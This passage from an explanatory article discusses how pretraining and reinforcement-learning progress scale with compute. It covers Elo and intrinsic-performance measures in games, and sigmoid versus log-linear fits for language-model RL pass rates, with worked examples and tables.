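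A fair comparison with RL has to account for this gap. Most RL curves show pass rates, which are close to what developers care about, while pretraining forecasts have the best record at predicting loss. Predicting a pass rate may be harder, so an RL forecast that is off by a few points is not necessarily worse than a pretraining forecast that gets the loss right to two decimal places.

### Pretraining scale in 2025 and 2026

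By the end of 2024, some researchers thought pretraining was nearly exhausted. Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* discusses a talk that December in which Ilya Sutskever argued that pretraining as the field knew it was ending because developers had run out of internet data. The formula shows why data would become a problem. If tokens have to grow as fast as parameters, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion needs about 216 trillion, according to projections by Hoffmann and colleagues.

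OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and trained with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, became the test case for the parameter-scaling curve. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared it with a trend drawn from Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend, but the product still disappointed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

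GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, lists a price of $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Running a token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, so every extra parameter adds to the cost of each answer.

The compute-optimal split doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training, so a developer may choose to train a smaller model on more data. Under the refitted formula, a model with 5 billion parameters trained on about 500 billion tokens reaches the same loss as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Training the smaller model takes about 25% more compute, but running it takes half as much per token.

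Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, reversing the trend towards larger runs. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the figures, and it covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Epoch AI argues that extra post-training (the stage that includes RL) brought a better return at the time, but that scaling it up on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more time, experiments and training data while OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary, since post-training could not grow faster than the total budget for long.

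Developers have found ways to ease both limits. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. Its training data included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The original formula does not fully account for either technique, because it has one number for parameters and treats all tokens as equally useful.

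Larger pretraining runs seem to have resumed in 2026. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*, from April, places Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud in a new class of larger models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Spud "a new pre-train". Neither description includes a parameter count or a compute figure.

OpenAI published more useful evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, charts the log-perplexity (another name for pretraining loss) of OpenAI's pretrained models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. Pachocki attributes a steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. He also writes that nobody knows the lowest achievable score for this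 text, so the chart can't show how much improvement is left.

The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little before then. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had a similar loss, even though OpenAI's products had improved enormously. Most of that improvement must have come from post-training and reasoning, which perplexity doesn't capture. Pachocki himself notes that letting a model reason at length greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity.

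The size of the 2026 improvement is less certain. Toby Ord has suggested that the chart's shape may be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts this. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, and loss per token depends on how much text each token covers. Microsoft has since reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, so the scores of the two companies' recent models can at least be compared.

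The chart's horizontal axis shows dates, which is its main weakness as evidence about parameter scaling. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the results as confirmation that pretraining still works, but he would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the loss fell because the runs were larger or because the training methods were better.

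Better methods alone might account for a large change in loss. Magic, a company that builds coding models, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to have matched the loss of DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic fitted a scaling law to its own runs, and on private code its loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte as compute rose about tenfold at each step. No independent group has confirmed the comparison with DeepSeek. If it is right, the change of method lowered loss more than a tenfold increase in compute would have, and a curve fitted to DeepSeek's older runs would not have predicted the improvement.

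## Choosing a measure on which RL progress is smooth

RL has no built-in score that changes as smoothly with compute as pretraining loss does. Researchers encountered this problem in games, where they could train hundreds of small agents with little compute. The two main replacements they tried for the game's own score were Elo ratings and a measure called intrinsic performance.

### Why reward is an uneven measure

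An agent's return is the total reward it collects in one episode, such as one attempt at a level. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, to show how return can rise unevenly as skill improves. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. It has to learn to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but it needs little extra skill to average 15 or 20. The learning curve is uneven because of how the designers gave out points. If they raised the final bonus to 50, the curve would change shape even if every agent played as before.

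Return can also jump because an RL agent produces its own training data. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyzed this effect in a toy problem where an agent must pick the right action in each of several situations. If the agent picks correctly with probability p, the average size of an update under a basic RL algorithm is proportional to p(1 − p). Under supervised learning, where the training data supply the right action, it is proportional to 1 − p. The supervised update is therefore 100 times larger at p = 0.01, but only twice as large at p = 0.5. The RL agent barely improves at a skill it almost never performs, then improves faster once it succeeds more often, so its average return can stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly.

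Some RL algorithms train a network on a prediction loss, but that loss can be a poor measure of progress. AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm for learning board games through self-play, trains a network to predict the winner and to suggest moves for a tree search. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) measured such networks' loss on positions generated by a game-solving program and found that it predicted poorly how playing strength scaled.

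### Elo ratings in board games

Elo ratings measure strength through the results of matches. If one player's rating is higher than another's by Δ points, its expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points gives odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 91%. Elo is therefore a logarithm of playing strength. If Elo rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, strength follows a power law in compute whose exponent is that number divided by 400.

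*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) applied this to Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each agent played 1,024 matches against every other agent in its pool. Individual runs followed a rough S-shape, from random play up to a plateau. Jones took the best rating at each level of compute across all runs. Along the rising part of this frontier, ratings gained about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, whatever the board size.

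At that slope, an agent with ten times its opponent's compute should win about 95% of the time, and one with twice the compute about 70%. Jones rounds the second figure to two-thirds and compares it to a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins that game exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that an agent might similarly have a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, but calls the match serendipity on the present evidence.

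Jones also found that curves fitted to smaller boards accurately predicted the frontier on larger ones, and that the error fell exponentially as the fit included more small boards. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. The forecast also included the ceiling, because Jones could fix the top of the scale using MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

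Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago and found a compute exponent of 0.55 in both games. That is 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Jones's figure. They could not tell whether the difference came from the games or from the networks, because Jones had varied both depth and width while they varied only width. In Connect Four, Elo kept following its trend with network size until agents were within 10 points of a perfect player.

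### Intrinsic performance

Most tasks have no opponent and so no obvious Elo rating. Hilton and colleagues instead measured performance in compute. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same average return. Suppose averaging 15 points in StarPilot takes a minimum of 10¹⁶ operations of training. Any agent that averages 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶, however much compute its own training used.

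This stretches the uneven parts of the return scale without changing the order of the agents. On the new scale, the learning curves followed a power law in N, the number of parameters, and E, the number of interactions with the game:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, and the other symbols are positive constants. The two terms play the same roles as the parameter and data terms in the pretraining formula. The law held in three video games including StarPilot, in a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and in a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. Hilton and colleagues had to leave out the start of training to get a good fit, including at least the first 1/64 of each run in the video games.

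They used the law to estimate how fast the best model size grows with compute. The exponent was between about 0.40 and 0.65 in the three video games and about 0.76 in Dota 2, compared with 0.50 for language models. They warn against relying on the exact values, partly because they did not run a separate learning-rate schedule for each compute budget. The constants multiplying these power laws varied far more. To be compute-efficient, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the simplest version of the digit task. A developer who knew the typical exponent would therefore still need new experiments to plan a run in a new environment.

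Intrinsic performance cannot forecast how well an agent from a larger run will play. By definition, the best agent trained with 10¹⁸ operations has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁸, whether it clears every level or has hardly improved. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that predicting unseen levels of performance needs another measure. They found suitable measures for two of their environments: TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo, for Dota 2, and the ratio of failures to successes for CoinRun, where an agent either collects a coin or fails.

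That ratio fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.40 in CoinRun's easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode, so ten times the compute divided it by about 2.5 and 3 respectively. An easy-mode agent that failed once for every 10 successes would, with ten times the compute, fail about once for every 25. If the law held throughout, the success rate would follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute and approach 100%. CoinRun is the closest case to language models, whose pass rates also average successes and failures.

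### An Elo rating for agents without opponents

Zheng and colleagues adapted Elo to single-player games. They set aside 1,024 instances of each game for evaluation and had every trained agent play all of them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won that instance, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They fitted Elo ratings to the win rates and set the rating of a randomly acting agent to zero.

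One of the two games was Starpilot, the same shooter, and the other was Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. The team trained all its agents with A2C, an algorithm in which a network learns both to choose actions and to predict return. It first searched for good learning rates and batch sizes at seven compute budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations. Rules fitted to the results at the smaller budgets predicted good settings for 10¹⁷ operations. In Starpilot, the predicted settings gave an average return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best settings in the search.

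The team then trained models of several sizes at six budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations, with ten random seeds for each configuration. At each budget, it fitted a parabola to the ratings and took the peak as the best achievable Elo. Using only the budgets up to 10¹⁷, it fitted a log-linear law:

Elo = d·log₁₀(C) + a

C is training compute in operations. The values of d and a were 241 and −3,186 in Starpilot, and 224 and −1,987 in Craftax. For Starpilot at 10¹⁷ operations, the formula gives 241 × 17 − 3,186, or 911 points, and each tenfold increase in compute adds another 241. A 241-point lead corresponds to odds of 10^(241/400), or about 4 to 1, so an agent should beat one trained with a tenth of the compute about 80% of the time. The Craftax slope implies a win rate of 78%.

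| Game | Compute (operations) | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 |

At 10¹⁹ operations, the forecasts were about 80 points too high in both games. An agent with the forecast rating would beat the real one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the forecast were exact. The law had predicted gains of roughly 450 to 480 points over the hundredfold increase in operations beyond the fitted data, so the shortfall was about a sixth of the predicted gain, which is a good result for an extrapolation that long. Forecasts of average return were much worse. A log-linear law for return fitted the Starpilot data well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the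 smaller runs.

The last step, from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations, is less encouraging. With models of the size the team's rule recommended, the rating rose by about 210 points in Starpilot but only about 123 in Craftax. The Craftax gain is little more than half the fitted slope and implies a win rate of 67%, well below the predicted 78%. The curve may be levelling off, or the settings may have been wrong for a run this large, since the team trained only one model size at 10¹⁹ operations and chose its settings by extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues present the 10¹⁸ results as the test of the laws' accuracy and the 10¹⁹ run as a demonstration of the laws in use. Pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would still take about 5,000 times as many operations as the 10¹⁹ run.

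### When learning one skill displaces another

Craftax results did not follow the usual pattern below the range used for the Elo fit. The larger of two models did better at 10¹⁴ operations, the smaller did better at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger did better again at 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues trace this to the rules of the game. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to unlock the way down. On the first level, the door to the dungeon is already open, so fighting earns reward but isn't necessary. Fighting is also easier to learn than reaching the door, which lies inside a mountain. Up to 10¹⁴ operations, the agents improved mainly by fighting better and seldom entered the dungeon. At 3 × 10¹⁴, they had learned to enter it and had stopped fighting.

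An agent needs more capacity when it adds a skill to those it already has, which favours a larger model. If it instead replaces one skill with another, it can reuse the same capacity, and a smaller model has the advantage because it needs less compute to run and can train on more gameplay for the same total compute. The team calls this explanation a conjecture, though the success rates for the two skills fit it.

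The team compares the swap to ray interference, which Schaul and colleagues described in their toy problem. It occurs when skills share parameters so that improving one makes another worse, and the agent learns fastest from what it already does fairly well. The stronger skill then improves at the weaker one's expense. Once the agent has mastered the stronger skill, learning almost stops until the weaker one slowly recovers. In a version with eight skills, each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. When Schaul and colleagues switched to supervised learning, the skills still interfered but the plateaus disappeared. Like the supervised version, pretraining uses fixed answers, which may be one reason its curves are smoother, although a toy problem is weak evidence about large networks.

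Board games are a longer-lasting exception. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in Checkers and Oware, Elo rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so many matches end in the same few nearly empty positions, which make up much of the training data. In Oware, the largest network first learned openings well, then got worse at them towards the end of training while still improving on late positions. Openings matter more because tree search can solve most endings without the network's help. The abundance of late positions does not fully explain the decline, since removing all of them from the training data did not fix it.

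Zheng and colleagues doubt that RL has a universal scaling law, and these cases support that doubt. They argue that scaling depends on how an environment's rules interact with its rewards, and that another learning algorithm might scale differently in the same game. Their Elo fit for Craftax starts at 10¹⁵ operations, after the larger model had regained its lead. A developer who had seen only that straight line would not have known about the earlier reversal, and could not rule out another at a larger scale.

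### What an Elo forecast leaves out

Elo ranks agents against one another, so a developer can't tell from a forecast rating what an agent will be able to do. The law forecast a rating of 2,267 for the Craftax agent trained with 10¹⁹ operations. That agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark's own scale, well above the previous published best of 20.6%, though it trained on 135 billion frames of the game, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent. Predicting the 54% score from the forecast rating would have required a separate curve linking Elo to the benchmark.

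To anticipate the ceiling, a forecaster also needs a rating scale with a known top. Jones used MoHex for this. Zheng and colleagues fixed only the bottom of their scale, with the random agent, so a forecaster can't tell from a rating of 2,267 how much improvement is left.

The single-player version also doesn't measure the size of a win. An agent that scores one point more than another on every instance wins 100% of the comparisons, just as it would if it scored ten times as much. In a task where a small gain in reward is worth little, a steep Elo curve could make progress look more valuable than it is.

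The choice of opponents can affect the slope too. When Jones rated each Hex agent only by its matches against one top agent, the slope rose from about 510 to 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, though the results were noisier. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Single-player scores can violate this assumption. Suppose three agents score 3, 2, 1, then 2, 1, 3, and then 1, 3, 2 on the same three levels. The first beats the second on two levels, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Elo would give all three the same rating and predict even matches.

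A developer who needs to know whether a model will fix 60% or 80% of the faults in a test set can read this directly from the pass rate, but not from an Elo rating.

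## Fitting and extrapolating an RL curve for a language model

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but the sigmoid curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to pass rates can level off anywhere below that. Their study, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

### The procedure

Most experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on worked examples of reasoning. The training problems came from Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 maths problems with checkable answers.

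1. It set aside 1,000 problems at random and trained on the rest, going through them several times.
2. After every 100 training steps, it had the model attempt each of the 1,000 problems 16 times and recorded the average pass rate.
3. It discarded the measurements from roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours.
4. It fitted the curve to the remaining measurements up to a cut-off, usually half of the planned compute.
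5. It extended the curve to the end of the planned run, continued training, and compared the new measurements with the forecast.

Each measurement uses 16,000 attempts, so random variation in the model's answers adds an error of at most about 0.4 percentage points. The 1,000 problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so the model is tested on new problems similar to those it trained on.

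The discarded period covers about one pass through the training problems. During this time the pass rate climbs quickly and almost linearly, before it begins to follow the formula. Researchers who fit pretraining curves often drop the start of training for a similar reason. In stable runs, the starting point of the fit made little difference. For the largest run, a fit to the measurements up to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645 whether it began at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours.

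### The formula and a worked example

The formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Fitting A, B and C_mid together proved difficult, so the team tried every combination of 71 values of A between 0.45 and 0.80 and 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

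Rearranging the formula makes B easier to interpret:

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

The left-hand side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. If B is 2, doubling the compute multiplies this ratio by four. Setting R₀ = 0 and A = 1 gives the law that Hilton and colleagues found in CoinRun, where the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of compute.

Suppose a run has R₀ = 0.25, A = 0.61, B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours. The values of R₀ and C_mid are invented, while A and B are close to the fit for the team's standard run. At 2,000 hours the model has made half of its total gain of 0.36, so it scores 0.43. At 8,000 hours, (C_mid/C)^B is 1/16, so the score is 0.25 + 0.36/1.0625 = 0.589. The score reaches 0.604 at 16,000 hours and 0.606 at 20,000, so the last 4,000 hours add only 0.2 percentage points.

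The table compares this sigmoid with two other curves. The log-linear law is a straight line with the same slope as the sigmoid's midpoint, about 0.41 per tenfold increase in compute. The power law has the same ceiling and B as the sigmoid.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear law | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.322 | 0.305 | −0.830 |
| 2,000 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.250 |
| 4,000 | 0.538 | 0.555 | 0.520 |
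| 8,000 | 0.589 | 0.680 | 0.588 |
| 16,000 | 0.604 | 0.804 | 0.604 |
| 20,000 | 0.606 | 0.844 | 0.606 |

Between 1,000 and 4,000 hours, the straight line stays within two points of the sigmoid, so a developer with noisy measurements could easily mistake one for the other. By 20,000 hours, the line is 24 points too high. The power law matches the sigmoid from 8,000 hours onwards, but it is 18 points too low at the midpoint and gives a negative pass rate at 1,000 hours.

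A run that stops early contains little information about its ceiling. So *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits a log-linear law, which it derives as a first-order approximation to the sigmoid for runs that have not saturated. It also fits the full sigmoid to its models with 20 million parameters, the only size with enough data to determine the curve.

### Why a power law gave a false ceiling

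A researcher used to pretraining would probably start with a power law, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues tried this on their largest run, which levelled off near 0.65. Fitting the power law to measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The fit gave the right ceiling only when it was limited to late measurements, such as those between 30,000 and 60,000 hours, when a forecast is much less useful.

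Under a power law, each doubling of compute brings a smaller gain than the one before, but on a sigmoid the gains grow until the midpoint. A power law can fit that early stretch only if its ceiling is very high. This run's midpoint was at about 10,900 hours, so the power-law fit that began at 1,500 hours included a long stretch of growing gains.

The invented run shows the same error. Suppose a developer fits a power law to only three measurements, taken at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 hours. The score rises by 0.108 between the first two and by 0.051, or 47% as much, between the last two. If every later doubling of compute adds 47% of the previous gain, future gains total 0.045, which implies a ceiling of 0.63. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

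| Measurements at (GPU-hours) | Ceiling implied by a power law |
|---|---|
| 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 | none, because the two gains are equal |
| 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 | 0.70 |
| 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 | 0.63 |
| 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 | 0.61 |

The true ceiling is 0.61. The estimate improves as the measurements move up the curve because a sigmoid turns into a power law near its top. When C is much larger than C_mid, the term (C_mid/C)^B is small, and 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x for small x. The formula then becomes

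R ≈ A − (A − R₀)·C_mid^B / C^B

This is a power law with D = (A − R₀)·C_mid^B. In the invented run, going from 8,000 to 16,000 hours shrinks the gap to the ceiling by a factor of 3.8, from 0.0212 to 0.0055. This is close to the factor of 4 that a power law with an exponent of 2 would give.

Despite this resemblance, a B larger than the pretraining exponents doesn't show that RL improves a model faster. The team's standard run had a B of 1.92, so near its ceiling, ten times the compute would shrink the remaining gap about 83-fold. In the pretraining example based on the refitted Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute removed about a third of the loss above the floor. But the RL figure describes the pass rate on a single collection of maths problems, while the pretraining figure describes the average error over all kinds of text, and a tiny fall in loss can produce a large rise in a pass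 rate. The RL gap also runs to a ceiling for one model and one set of problems, which may be far below 100%, whereas the pretraining gap runs to the loss of a perfect predictor.

Even among RL runs, values of B are hard to compare unless the curves have the same ceiling, A. Khatri and colleagues refitted their curves with a shared A before ranking training methods by B.

### The two large forecasts

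For the model with 8 billion parameters, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and forecast the pass rate up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, the team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 45,000. Both models' pass rates stayed close to the forecasts. The team also fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a series of smaller runs, and the results stayed close to those curves up to 16,000.

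To estimate the error, the team trained the same model three times with the same settings. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so the team adopted ±0.02 as its margin for A. The difference between a method with a fitted ceiling of 0.61 and one with 0.60 is within that margin. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which applies the same formula to a model that learns to prove theorems, checked its fits by discarding up to 30% of the data from the end of training and, separately, half of the points at random. The fitted ceiling varied by 1.1%. The paper measures the share of training problems solved so far, which can never fall, and this probably helps keep the curve smooth. It also notes that nobody can observe the true ceiling, because that would take unlimited compute.

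The two large forecasts were less demanding than the distances suggest. According to the fitted values for the 8-billion-parameter run, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. Even if its starting pass rate had been zero, that left a rise of only about 3 percentage points to predict, so a forecast of no further improvement would have been nearly right. Llama 4 Scout had made about 90% of its gain when its forecast began, which left at most 6 points. The sigmoid did better than the alternatives, since a log-linear law would have overshot and the early power law had the wrong ceiling. But both forecasts began after most of the levelling off, so a developer can't judge from them how well the method finds a ceiling from measurements around the midpoint.

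### Which design choices raised the ceiling

The team mainly used the curve to choose between training methods. A method that learns fast can look better after a short run, then lose to a slower one with a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues write in their slides that developers "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer".

The team began with a method similar to GRPO and changed one part at a time. Two changes raised the ceiling by a large margin:

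- **The loss function.** GRPO and a variant called DAPO stop learning from a token once its probability has moved too far in one update. CISPO, the replacement the team chose, limits the weight of such a token but keeps learning from it.
- **Numerical precision.** The GPUs that generate rollouts and those that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer reduces the mismatch, and it raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

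Other changes mainly affected speed. In the usual set-up, the model generates a large batch of rollouts, then trains on it over several updates, so the later updates use rollouts from an outdated version of the model. PipelineRL sends the new parameters to the generating GPUs after every update, even mid-rollout. It reached a similar ceiling with much less compute. Changing how the advantages were scaled made almost no difference.

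These early comparisons used only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. With a measurement roughly every 150 GPU-hours and the first 1,500 discarded, about 17 points were left to fit each curve's three values. The ±0.02 margin comes from longer and more stable runs, so it may be too small for these comparisons.

The team then combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL, changed one part at a time back to its original version, and trained each variant for 16,000 hours. Nearly all of the ceilings now fell within the ±0.02 margin, including those for the old loss function and the lower precision. The variants differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO's loss, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. A choice's effect on the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the method. Higher precision had made up for a weakness in the older loss functions, and CISPO largely avoids that weakness,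 although higher precision helped again when the team trained Llama 4 Scout.

Even the paper's classification varies. Its curriculum drops problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. The abstract lists this among the choices that mostly affect efficiency, but it raised the ceiling in the early comparisons. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) uses the formula as "a reading device rather than a universal law", which seems about right for these comparisons.

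The clearest increases in the ceiling came from using more of something. The table gives the fitted values for the larger ScaleRL runs.

| Run | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (768 rollouts per step) | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
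| Maths and code together, maths score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
| Maths and code together, code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches both raised the ceiling by 0.035 but more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard run and the larger-batch run both started from a pass rate of 0.25. These values would then put them at 0.60 and 0.51 after 16,000 hours. The larger-batch run would overtake the standard run at about 42,000 hours, so a developer who compared raw scores at 16,000 hours would pick the standard method, which has the lower ceiling.

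The team also varied the number of rollouts per problem while keeping the total batch size the same, and describes the resulting curves as essentially unchanged. However, the run with 8 rollouts per problem had a ceiling of 0.585, which is 0.025 below the standard run's and slightly outside the margin.

None of this applies to a run that breaks down, because a formula that can only rise toward a ceiling cannot describe a falling score. When the team trained with a version of DeepSeek's GRPO method, the run became unstable after 6,000 hours. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with three other models in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They had to find stable settings before they could fit smooth sigmoids, and the settings that worked on easy problems destabilised training on hard ones. They also fitted their curves only to checkpoints that set a new best score. This suits their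 aim of finding the best result for each amount of compute, but it hides the dips a developer would see during a real run.

### An independent test of the sigmoid and log-linear laws

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team at Berkeley, tested both laws on public benchmarks instead of held-out training problems. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 maths problems in one run and added 5,000 coding problems in another. They fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear law to the scores up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

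The benchmarks were MATH500 and two years of AIME for maths, LiveCodeBench for coding, and ACPBench for planning. Both laws fitted the data up to step 200 with an R² above 0.99 "on average", which must refer to the average score across benchmarks, because R² for individual benchmarks ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99. The two curves were often almost impossible to tell apart.

After step 200, the maths run stayed closer to the log-linear law than to the sigmoid. The run with maths and code began to saturate, and the sigmoid gave better forecasts for its average score and most of its benchmarks, while the log-linear law overshot by a growing margin. A developer could not have known which law to use from the quality of the earlier fits.

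Forecasts over this distance were reliable for the maths benchmarks but less reliable for coding and planning, and individual benchmarks were less predictable than their average. Both runs trained mostly on maths, so these results are some evidence that forecasts work best on tasks close to the training problems. Khatri and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained with small batches. Scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising.

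The fitted ceilings in the Berkeley study also show that a good fit can reveal little about long-run performance. For the maths run on MATH500, the best-fitting sigmoid had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the team allowed, and a midpoint near the end of the fitted data. On LiveCodeBench the ceiling was again 100%, but the midpoint lay beyond a million GPU-hours. For the run with maths and code, fitting the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating such values as real performance limits.

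### Deriving both laws from the choice of strategy

Khatri and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it fitted well, and Cheng and colleagues tried to explain why either law should fit. In their mathematical model, a language model answers a problem by choosing a strategy, such as checking every pair of numbers or sorting the list first, and then carrying it out. Only some strategies can lead to a correct answer. Let u be the probability that the language model chooses one of them.

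The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Training uses a single problem.
- The model has already become as good as it will get at carrying out strategies, so the score now changes only through u.
- All the valid strategies start out equally likely, and so do all the invalid ones.
- The updates are very small, and the penalty for moving away from the original model is close to zero.
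- Learning to prefer valid strategies on the training problem also raises scores on the benchmark problems.

Under these assumptions, u changes at the rate

du/dC = k·u²(1 − u)²

Here k is a constant and C is the training time since the model stopped improving at carrying out strategies, used as a stand-in for compute. Progress is slow when u is close to 0, as in the toy problem of Schaul and colleagues. It is fastest at u = 0.5 and slows again near 1, when few failures are left to correct. At u = 0.05 or 0.95, the rate is about 1/28 of the rate at 0.5.

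Over a limited range, a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both approximate the solution closely, though neither matches it exactly. Cheng and colleagues prove that the largest error of either approximation shrinks with the square of the range that u covers, so for narrow ranges, halving the range cuts the possible error to about a quarter. This is consistent with their training results, where both laws fitted the same stretch and then diverged.

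The size of the error is less clear. The main text gives bounds below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points, but an appendix example in which u goes from 65% to 95% has bounds of about 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the log-linear law.

The derivation's assumptions are also far from a real run. The experiments used tens of thousands of problems, and GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group, a step the derivation leaves out. When u is close to 1, the equation implies that the failure rate on the training problem falls in proportion to 1/C, which corresponds to B = 1. Khatri and colleagues found values of B between 1.65 and 2.44 in their larger maths runs. The derivation gives a plausible reason for the general shape, but a developer could not use it to calculate B or the ceiling in advance. It justifies both laws only within the fitted range, so it gives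 no reason to prefer either one beyond that range.

### How far ahead the forecasts hold

Published tests of RL forecasts for language models extend to about two to three times the compute used to fit the curve. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated their Elo law over a hundredfold increase in compute, but they studied small game-playing agents, and Elo ratings have no upper limit.

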